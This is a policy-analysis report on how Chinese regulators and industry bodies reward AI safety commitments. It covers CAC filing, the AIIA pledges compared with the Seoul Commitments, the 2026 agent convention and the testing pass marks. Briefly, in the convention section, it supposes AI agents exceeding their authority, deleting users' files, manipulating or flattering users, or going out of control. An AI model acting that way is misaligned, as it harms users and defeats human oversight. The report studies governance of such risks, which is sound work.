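# Beijing's endorsement and regulatory favour as rewards for Chinese firms' AI safety commitments

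## The government bodies that Chinese AI developers answer to

Chinese AI developers need their government's permission to offer a chatbot to the public. Many receive subsidies or state-backed investment, and some sit on the committees that write the standards they must meet. Officials can therefore reward a firm for taking part in safety work, such as signing the voluntary Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that a state-sponsored industry association published in December 2024. Whether such rewards change what firms do matters to foreign governments and others who want safety commitments from Chinese developers. They can make an offer to Beijing, to an institute or association close to the state, or to the firm itself.

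No single ministry runs Chinese AI policy. Ministries belong to the State Council, China's cabinet, but those that deal with AI also report to commissions of the Chinese Communist Party, where most of the political power lies. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Carnegie Endowment researcher Sheehan maps these lines of authority as they stood after the US–China summit of May 2026. He warns that parts of his map are informed speculation, because outsiders cannot easily see the rivalries between agencies. The bodies that matter most to developers differ considerably in how they can help or penalise them.

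| Body | Answers to | Power over a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | A Party commission on cyberspace | Can hold back a public generative AI service |
| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | CAC | Writes the standards that firms must meet to launch |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State Council | Promotes and helps to fund the industry; shares in rule-making |
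| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | Tests models and publishes results |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | MIIT, largely through CAICT | Gives recognition; steers some prizes and subsidies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Unclear | Gives its member institutions standing abroad |
| City and provincial governments | Higher levels of Party and state | Pay subsidies, invest, and supervise local firms |

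### The internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over developers. It assesses and lists a generative AI service before the company opens it to the public, a procedure called 备案 in Chinese and usually "filing" in English. A company whose service does not pass cannot lawfully offer it to the public.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) started out managing online content. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, date its rise over the technology industry to 2020–2022, when it extended its reach to cybersecurity, data and algorithms. It issued rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, and the latter created a mandatory register of algorithms that it later adapted for generative AI. The CAC also has strong, direct political connections, as it serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs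 Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". For most of this period the CAC's main concern under that heading was political: what it calls content security, or keeping AI from producing or spreading material that would undermine the state's controls on speech. Sheehan sees a wider range of concerns over roughly the past two years, including psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

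TC260 turns these concerns into requirements that engineers can follow. It sits under the CAC, as does CNCERT, the national cyber incident response centre. In 2025 the two published the AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of risks that gives considerable space to extreme ones such as loss of human control. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and security to write standards based on the framework, and according to AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), agent safety is one of six priorities in the committee's work plan for this year. The committee does not issue licences, and its influence comes from the CAC, whose officials use its standards when deciding on launches.

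Firms can influence the rules that govern them. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, and large companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July 2023, addressed many of the objections. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed it second, after the CAC. Signature order matters in Chinese government, and Singer and Sheehan read the NDRC's position as a sign that the leadership wanted to give growth more weight relative to control.

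### The industry ministry, its institute and its alliance

MIIT, by contrast, is responsible for growing the AI industry and getting factories and other businesses to use its products. It co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them through subordinate bodies. It can also help to fund firms. With the Anhui provincial government, it founded an AI industrial zone in Hefei with a 5 billion yuan fund. It has also begun to lead on some rules. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) describes trial measures from MIIT and nine other departments under which experts review high-risk AI activities. These measures create a route of oversight that does not start with the CAC.

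CAICT, the ministry's research institute, has expertise but little formal authority. Since April 2024 it has run a safety benchmark for Chinese models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, credits the benchmark's regular updates partly to CAICT's work with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings companies in as participants. A good result may help a firm's reputation with customers and officials, but CAICT cannot take a model off the market if it does badly.

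MIIT and CAICT reach most of the industry through the AIIA. A group of institutions led by the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and the CAC founded it in October 2017 to help carry out that year's national AI plan. Luong and Arnold (2021) examined the alliance's membership list as of March 2020 in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Of the 567 members listed, 511 were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance. State-owned enterprises and government members were concentrated in its leadership. They made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, 19 percent of the next tier and 9 percent of ordinary members.

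Luong and Arnold also found that the alliance helped choose which firms got public money. Finalists in its competitions typically received venture capital, tax benefits, research subsidies or office space. iDeepWise, for example, won the alliance's 2018 medical AI contest and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Such sums would matter little to Alibaba but could decide whether a start-up survived. However, the prize was for medical AI, and Luong and Arnold do not mention safety conduct.

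The alliance has more than doubled in size since then. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, gives 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups as of February 2026, and 337 new members in 2025. Because the alliance is so large, membership is weak evidence of any one firm's conduct.

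Most of the people who run the alliance come from MIIT or bodies linked to it. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, chairs its Strategic Committee. China Daily (2025) lists Wei Kai, who presented the alliance's annual report as head of its General Group, as director of CAICT's AI research institute. Wang Aihua, one of the alliance's deputy secretaries-general, is CAICT's deputy chief engineer, according to Caijing's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026), a report on the September launch of an AIIA committee for entertainment. At that launch, a CAICT lawyer explained a draft regulation on digital humans to an audience that included people from AI companies and video platforms. Learning early how officials interpret a coming rule is a modest benefit of membership.

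### Parallel bodies on the regulator's side

The CAC has its own channels to the same companies. In October 2023 the Cybersecurity Association of China set up a committee on AI security governance, with 58 founding organisations. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* lists Alibaba Cloud and Huawei among the initiators. The members elected Lu Wei, vice director of CNCERT, as the first chairman. His role puts the committee close to the CAC, much as CAICT's staff put the AIIA close to MIIT. The committee's stated work included the security of large language models, content security, data protection and "industry self-discipline", which CAICT's president also listed among the AIIA's aims for 2026.

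Alibaba and Huawei were members of the AIIA and initiators of the CAC-side committee. Joining both takes little effort for a large firm, and it avoids having to guess which agency will matter more. To interpret a Chinese company's place on a safety committee, an outsider therefore needs to know which agency is behind it and whether that agency controls anything the company needs.

Standards work is duplicated in the same way. MIIT has its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, and Wei Kai is its secretary general too. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that by April 2026 the committee had over 1,000 member organisations and had issued 23 standards, with another 261 in preparation, some of them on evaluating large models and on safety governance. The two sides do cooperate. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* records that the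 CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Still, working on a standard for MIIT/TC1 does not by itself advance a developer's filing with the CAC.

### The association that faces abroad

Foreign visitors are likely to meet CnAISDA first. Its founders launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and its members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not test models itself, although several of its members do.

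CnAISDA's place in the hierarchy is uncertain. Singer and colleagues thought its claim to government support was credible but could not determine the exact relationship. Sheehan has since heard that it comes under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government, and he doubts it has any power its members didn't already have. Nothing in either account suggests that CnAISDA can stop a product or pay a developer.

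Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on the planned talks between Washington and Beijing about AI, finds that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models often lack regulatory power and the officials with that power often lack specialists. CAICT and the CAC fit that description fairly well, since CAICT has a longer record of testing and the CAC has the power to hold back a launch.

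### City and provincial governments

Much of the money available to AI developers is local. Since the national plan of 2017, provinces and cities have competed for AI companies with research parks, subsidies and investment funds, and have set their own targets. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Some local money has come with conditions. Luong and Arnold found that Hangzhou required companies to take part in the city's technology industry alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies, and that Wuhan reserved part of its AI investment subsidies for projects with alliance participation.

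Local officials can also make business harder for AI developers. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, authorities in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

### When a benefit rewards safety

Any of these bodies can offer firms something valuable in the name of safety. The benefit gives a firm a reason to act more safely only if the firm values it, firms that decline the terms go without it, and receiving it depends on behaviour that someone checks. A subsidy open to every AI company in a city, for example, gives none of them a reason to change. A conditional benefit is one that a firm gets if it does a stated thing and loses if it does not.

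A little algebra makes the last requirement precise. Let V be the value of the benefit to the firm and c the cost of carrying out the commitment, in staff, computing and delay. Let p1 be the firm's chance of receiving the benefit if it carries the commitment out, and p0 its chance if it does not. Carrying it out is worth p1 × V − c on average, and not doing so is worth p0 × V. The firm does better by carrying it out when

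V × (p1 − p0) > c

In this invented example, a city offers a subsidy worth 10 million yuan and favours firms that sign a pledge to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. A firm has a 90 percent chance of the subsidy if it signs and a 10 percent chance if it does not. Signing therefore raises its expected subsidy by 8 million yuan and costs only 50,000 yuan in lawyers' time, so the firm signs. The tests cost another 4 million yuan, and whether the firm runs them depends on how the city checks.

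| What the city checks after signing | p1 | p0 | V × (p1 − p0) | Does the firm run the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| A form that the firm fills in itself | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 million yuan | No |
| A report from an outside laboratory | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7 million yuan | Yes |

With no check, the city is paying only for a signature. Doubling the subsidy to 20 million yuan would make signing twice as attractive but give the firm no more reason to test, because it would receive the money either way. With the weak check, doubling the subsidy raises the gain from testing to 6 million yuan, which is more than the tests cost. A bigger reward can therefore make up for a weak check, but it can't replace checking altogether.

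The benefit V can be money, permission to launch, a seat on a committee, or the avoidance of trouble with the authorities. Chinese technology firms have had reason to value avoiding trouble since the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when the authorities halted Ant Group's stock market listing and fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars. If a firm would have run the safety tests anyway because its customers ask for them, its extra cost c is zero, and the benefit did not cause the tests.

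Regulatory approval encourages a safety practice only if the regulator checks for that practice. When a regulator examines how a chatbot answers questions about Tiananmen, political filtering makes more difference to the developer's chance of approval, so the developer will spend heavily on it. However much the developer wants the permit, this examination doesn't increase its incentive to test for biological misuse.

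## The industry alliance's safety commitments and their official backing

CAICT drafted the safety commitments that the AIIA published in December 2024. Signatories make six promises about how they manage, test and explain their AI models. The promises have no legal force, but Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that MIIT's ties to CAICT and the alliance give them implicit government backing. He notes that industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities.

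The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) listed 17 first signers. Six were among the country's largest technology businesses: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were younger developers of large models, while SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm were older AI companies. The others were the security company 360, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot was not on the list, although Singer counted it among the start-ups with models close to the best American ones.

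### What a signer promises

Under the first commitment, a company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team and manages risks from development through to deployment. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" measures when it releases a model openly for download. An outsider could check whether the leader and the team exist, but the baselines are much vaguer. The commitment does not specify which risks need a baseline or what happens when a model fails to meet one. In the Chinese wording that CAICT used for a 2025 version, the baselines fit practical needs, which each company judges for itself.

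CAICT's later advice to industry shows how differently companies can read such a clause. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by CAICT (中国信息通信研究院), uses Alibaba as its example for red lines and OpenAI as its example for frontier risk. Alibaba checks its products for compliance on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, while OpenAI's framework makes deployment depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are. A signer could adopt either approach and say that it had set a baseline.

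Under the second commitment, companies red-team each model before releasing or updating it, meaning that specialists attack it to find its failures. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields where businesses want to use AI, such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Wrong medical advice therefore clearly falls within the commitment, but the list does not include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company can use its own staff, choose its own tests and decide what counts as passing. Even if every signer published its results, they would be difficult to compare. CAICT acknowledges that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark and that different institutions' results are inconsistent.

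The third commitment, on data security, is more precise. Signers promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful or false material in the training data. They also promise to encrypt business data, control who can see it, and stop models from revealing trade secrets, private information or documents that users have uploaded. An auditor could verify most of this. But any developer that sells to banks or hospitals probably needs these protections to win customers, so signing may add little to what it already does.

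The fourth commitment covers the software and hardware on which AI systems run. Companies commit to monitoring them, carrying out regular penetration tests (attempts to break in), and keeping an incident response procedure that assigns responsibility and includes improvements afterwards. The commitment sets no interval for the tests.

Under the fifth commitment, on transparency, signers disclose how they govern safety and explain their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can inform the public of risks in model documentation or service agreements. They do not have to publish test results or the baselines they set under the first commitment, and the text has no deadline.

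Only the sixth commitment mentions loss of control, which it treats as a research subject. Companies promise to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots and other physical systems, and to share their findings. They also promise to develop AI that helps with pressing social problems.

None of the six sets a point at which a company must stop developing a model or hold back its release.

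### Differences from the Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments had announced the Seoul Commitments seven months before the AIIA commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among them, later signed the AIIA commitments too. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

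Singer thinks the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul one, because the two are closely similar and share some identical phrases. He sees this as part of a pattern in Chinese diplomacy. Beijing also launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. A domestic version lets Beijing present a foreign idea as Chinese, which makes it easier to defend at home.

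| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Safe and reliable AI products | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Limit on risk | "Realistic" baselines, set by the company | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk, set by the company and published |
| If a model exceeds the limit | No stated action | The company does not develop or deploy it |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats |
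| Published plan | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline | A safety framework, due before the next summit in early 2025 |
| Responsibility | A leader and a specialist team | Internal accountability rules and enough resources |
| Information about models | Abilities, suitable uses and limitations | Abilities, limitations and suitable uses |
| Security | Training data, business data and infrastructure | Unreleased model weights, including against insiders |
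| Flaws found by outsiders | No clause | Incentives for others to find and report them |
| Open release of models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate clause |
| AI-generated audio and images | No clause | Ways for users to recognise them |
| Research | Study of new risks; AI for social problems | Research on risks; AI for global challenges |

The most important difference between the AIIA commitments and the Seoul Commitments is what a company must do when a test goes badly. Suppose a company finds before release that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards do not prevent this. If the company has signed only the AIIA commitments, it can still release the model. It has already done the testing it promised, though the fifth commitment may oblige it to mention the risk in its documentation. A signer of the Seoul Commitments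 has promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, explains that each signer of the Seoul promise decides which risks it would deem intolerable. A company could therefore set its threshold so high that no model would reach it. But it has to publish the threshold, so outsiders can criticise it or point out that a released model has crossed it. The AIIA text gives them no comparable threshold to hold a company to.

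Singer suggests an economic reason for leaving out red lines: Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies had hurt confidence, and red lines could have looked too restrictive. CAICT still plays down red lines. Its 2026 report describes the Seoul Commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release and doesn't mention the thresholds.

The Chinese text is more detailed on data and infrastructure security. It also addresses open models, which matter more to China's industry because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their best models. A developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, so safety measures must come before release. The clause on open models does not specify which measures would be appropriate.

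The missing clause on AI-generated content matters less in practice. CAICT's report lists visible and hidden labels on such content among companies' compliance duties, so a promise to add them would have repeated an existing obligation.

### The 2019 draft pledge

The alliance had tried before to get companies to accept common promises. On 31 May 2019 it released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and invited comments for a month. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the draft's 18 articles in English. Most of them set out general principles, such as fairness, privacy and avoiding harm, and Article 8 encourages companies to develop insurance against harm from AI.

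Article 5 more specifically calls for people to be able to supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to prevent harm from a loss of control. This is a more direct promise than the 2024 research clause, and the same alliance made it when AI systems were far less capable. The 2019 draft was otherwise looser. It covered universities and research institutes as well as companies, did not specify when developers had to test a system, and named no signers. New America noted that it was unclear whether all AIIA members would sign a final version.

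The pledge may have mattered more as preparation for regulation. Singer writes that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 commitments also become the basis for rules, companies that build safety teams and testing procedures now will find those rules cheaper to meet. This gives companies little reason to sign, however, because the text is public and a competitor that never signed could prepare just as well.

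### The disclosures and framework of July 2025

In July 2025, seven months after the launch, CAICT collected evidence of what signers were doing, and 18 companies published accounts of their practices under the six commitments, according to its report. By January 2026 the number of signers had risen to 22. Four of them had not taken part in the July round, though some may have signed after it.

CAICT set up a website for the disclosures, which gave companies a set place and date to fulfil their promise of transparency. Readers could easily spot a company that published nothing, but not one that tested poorly and described its work well, because companies wrote the disclosures themselves. The disclosures also cannot show whether a company adopted a practice because it had signed the commitments.

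On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT led the release of the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. CnAISDA hosted the session, where Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president and the AIIA's secretary-general, presented the framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state institute. Shanghai's executive vice-mayor and the head of a centre under the NDRC also spoke. 安全内参 (2025), a Chinese security news site, republished CAICT's announcement and the framework's full text in Chinese and English.

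The framework keeps the first five commitments almost word for word. In the sixth, developers now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. This makes the framework stronger on misuse and brings it closer to the Seoul concern with severe harm, although it doesn't specify the fields or scenarios. The new wording also drops the earlier reference to uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which makes the framework weaker on loss of control. It still has no threshold for stopping.

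In a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to join global discussions on AI safety, share experience of managing risks, and support public education and skills training. The Chinese version describes self-discipline as a key to earning the trust of society, but in CAICT's English version it earns the trust of "the international community", which suggests that CAICT had foreign readers in mind for the translation.

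Commentators disagree about whether companies were supposed to sign this document. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a second round of commitments and calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent". A reader commenting on the article called this highly misleading, arguing that the framework was the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

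CAICT's announcement presents the framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members and lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence reveals little about its attitude to safety. CAICT's report six months later counts signers only for the 2024 commitments, which also suggests that companies did not sign the framework separately. The framework consists of promises about how developers will behave, in nearly the same words as the text that companies had signed. It therefore reads less like a work plan than a revised version of that text for an international audience, one that CAICT hoped existing signers would follow. CAICT said it would carry out the framework with those signers through disclosure and testing.

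### The agent convention of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, CAICT and a group of companies released the next set of promises, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which has 20 founding organisations. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names most of them, including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei, Baidu, Xiaomi, OPPO, 360 and Douyin, ByteDance's short-video business. IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》* adds Volcano Engine.

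The two reports name seven of the 17 first signers of the AIIA commitments among the founders, but not DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax. Several founders make phones or run large apps, through which agents reach users. This may explain the choice of founders better than differences in how much the companies care about safety.

This convention has clearer official backing than the AIIA commitments had. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting, and CAICT presented the result as a way to carry out the joint guidelines on agents of May 2026. The founders were therefore helping the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT.

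They were also supporting Chinese diplomacy. In July 2026 the CAC and other organisations had proposed an international initiative on trust, interconnection and interoperability among agents (CADE, *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, 2026). The forum at Wuzhen took up the same theme. With the convention, the CAC could show foreign governments that large Chinese companies had already agreed on similar principles at home.

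The eight measures cover both safety and business. Several concern how agents from different companies find each other, connect and share tasks, and another promotes the use of agents across industry. CAICT's vice-president, Ao Li, expects agents to need trusted organisations to manage identities and connections, and a business model to support them. Companies have commercial reasons to want a say in this system, and a founding member can hope to influence it before its competitors do.

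The founders promise to develop risk assessment, monitoring during operation, controls on behaviour and a cut-off for abnormal activity. According to *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, they want to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private information or going out of control. Users are to keep the final say over important matters. The founders also promise to guard against manipulation and excessive flattery.

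The cut-off is the closest any of these Chinese texts comes to a stop rule, and it resembles the human takeover in the 2019 draft. It applies to an agent that is already running. If an agent began deleting a customer's files without permission, for example, the system should halt it. But the clause would not require a company that found the same tendency in testing to delay the launch.

### What signers received

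Publicity is the easiest reward to identify. Eight days after the Wuzhen release, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026) covered the convention in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper. Interviewed for the article, Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun said that his company's safety system limits agents' permissions, blocks dangerous operations automatically, and records which data and tools they use. The article contains no independent check of these statements. The same day, 人民网, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, reprinted the feature, including Tencent's account, as *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

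Such coverage has some value to a company that wants government customers or good relations with regulators, but a company did not have to be a founder of the convention to get it. The same article featured a Siemens executive, whose company is not among the founders named in press reports. Tencent is so large that journalists would probably seek its views on agents even if it had not signed. A smaller company might gain more from being named beside Huawei.

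The 2025 World AI Conference gave signers an international audience. According to an announcement by CAICT, which runs the commitments project, China used the event to promote leading companies' voluntary commitments and their results, and foreign colleagues praised them highly. The framework session was mainly for officials, scientists and research institutes, and the announcement lists no company on the stage.

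CAICT also promised to involve signers in disclosure and testing, and in its 2026 report it thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their help. Access to the people who write guidance for the industry may benefit signers more than a newspaper article. But CAICT thanked several universities too, so it evidently consults organisations that have made no such commitments.

The CAC, which has far more power over companies, commended some by name in a notice from a campaign against abuses of AI, reproduced by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). It credited Huawei with starting to check in its app store whether generative AI services had completed their filing, and MiniMax with blocking attempts to use its model to write viruses and phishing software. It also credited DeepSeek with adding a way to detect anomalies in its data processing, and Alibaba and Zhipu with improving their content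 controls. All five had signed the AIIA commitments, but the notice links its praise to these particular measures. If officials checked the measures, such praise gives a company more reason to act than being listed as a signatory does.

The greatest honours seem to follow technical success. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual work report. Singer takes the invitation as a sign of growing high-level interest in China's most advanced AI. DeepSeek had signed the commitments only a month earlier, but the timing does not show that signing earned Liang the invitation.

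The AIIA commitments, CAICT's announcement of the 2025 framework and the press reports on the agent convention mention no subsidy, faster approval or government contract for companies that sign. The 2024 and 2025 texts also contain no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for removing a signer. A local government might still favour signers, as Hangzhou once did with participants in its technology alliance. Without such an arrangement, a company that signs and does nothing more risks some embarrassment at the next round of disclosures, but it doesn't risk losing money or its permission to operate.

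## How a generative AI service is filed with the cyberspace regulator

A company that breaks its AIIA commitments can stay in business, but one that releases a chatbot to the public without a generative AI filing may have to withdraw it. Suppose a Beijing start-up has built a homework chatbot by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen model (training it further on the start-up's own data) and now wants to offer it to schoolchildren.

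### Which services need a filing

The CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023, cover companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The measures require a company to file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase that officials in practice apply to nearly every public chatbot and image generator. A company does not have to file a tool that only its own staff use.

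Services sold to other businesses are a harder case, because the Measures do not define "the public". The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) sets out two readings in *外资企业大模型落地中国*. Under the narrower one, a service for a closed group of named corporate customers is not public. Under the broader one, a standard product that any business can buy is public even if no consumer sees it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that officials tended towards the broader reading. Between April and June 2024, its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the procedure.

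Companies that only use someone else's filed model can follow a lighter process called registration (登记), which normally avoids a full review of how the developer trained the model. An app that sends its users' questions to a filed model through an API registers with the local CAC office. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) lists the ride-hailing company Didi's customer service assistant and a dictionary from the Xinhua news agency among recent registrations.

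It can be unclear whether a fine-tuned model needs a full filing or only a registration. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a 2026 legal commentary, writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a document library would not normally change its status. A full filing is more likely to be needed when a company substantially retrains a model and controls the separate model that results, but the public rules set no threshold for how much retraining that takes. The homework start-up has changed Qwen's internal parameters and runs the modified model itself, so it should expect to file. If officials accepted a registration instead, it would have much less to prepare.

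Foreign companies use both routes. Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company built its in-car assistant on a ByteDance model, while Siemens completed a separate filing for its own model in December 2025. Jincheng Tongda & Neal consider it impractical to serve the Chinese public directly from a model abroad.

### The earlier algorithm filing

Most companies start with the algorithm filing, an older and easier procedure. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required providers to file details of their algorithm within ten working days after launch, and later rules on deepfakes repeated the requirement. The Interim Measures refer back to this filing and, on paper, add nothing else. In practice, officials built a second, much tougher procedure for generative AI. Bit Wise's lawyers called the result "dual registration" and described the algorithm filing as largely a formality.

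The two procedures produce separate lists, which makes some published counts confusing. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records dating up to November 2025. Most of them must be algorithm filings, because the CAC's list of generative AI services and applications had fewer than 1,200 entries at the end of that year.

### The self-assessment and its pass marks

For the second procedure, the start-up has to test its own model and data and submit the results. It prepares a safety self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The report alone is over 100 pages long, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.

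The numbers come from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that TC260 administers and that took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the full text. The standard lists 31 risks in training data and model answers. Eight concern political and illegal content, from inciting subversion to promoting pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

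The keyword list, which the company uses to filter training data and detect forbidden requests, must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and illegal risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the company chooses how to distribute the other three-quarters of the list.

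The start-up also writes three banks of test questions and updates them monthly. The largest has at least 2,000 questions across all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The start-up then draws random samples from the banks.

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent free of the listed risks |
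| Training data, by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent free of the listed risks |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent free of the listed risks |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |

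The last two checks are hard to pass together. The simplest way to avoid a politically unacceptable answer is to refuse anything that sounds political, but the bank of questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A homework chatbot that declined every question about modern Chinese history would fail. The start-up has to teach the model acceptable answers, which takes more work than blocking words.

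Because the company writes the questions, it also influences the test's difficulty. Suppose the start-up's model gives unacceptable answers to 20 percent of difficult questions and 2 percent of easy ones. If half the bank is difficult, 11 percent of answers are unacceptable and the model fails. If the company cuts the share of difficult questions to 40 percent, the figure falls to 9.2 percent and the same model passes. Officials can correct for this only by reading the questions or asking their own. Companies seem to prepare for such checks. ChinaTalk, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that they use 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the minimum.

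### What changed from the 2024 technical document

TC260 published an earlier version of the 2025 standard as a technical document in February 2024, which CSET translated into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The pass marks are the same in both versions. The 2024 document set them all as requirements in its main text. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 percent mark for answers in the main text, along with a rule against using any data source with more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content, and moves the other marks to an appendix of reference methods. An assessor who follows those methods would still fail a model that misses one of the marks, so the move probably makes little difference to applicants.

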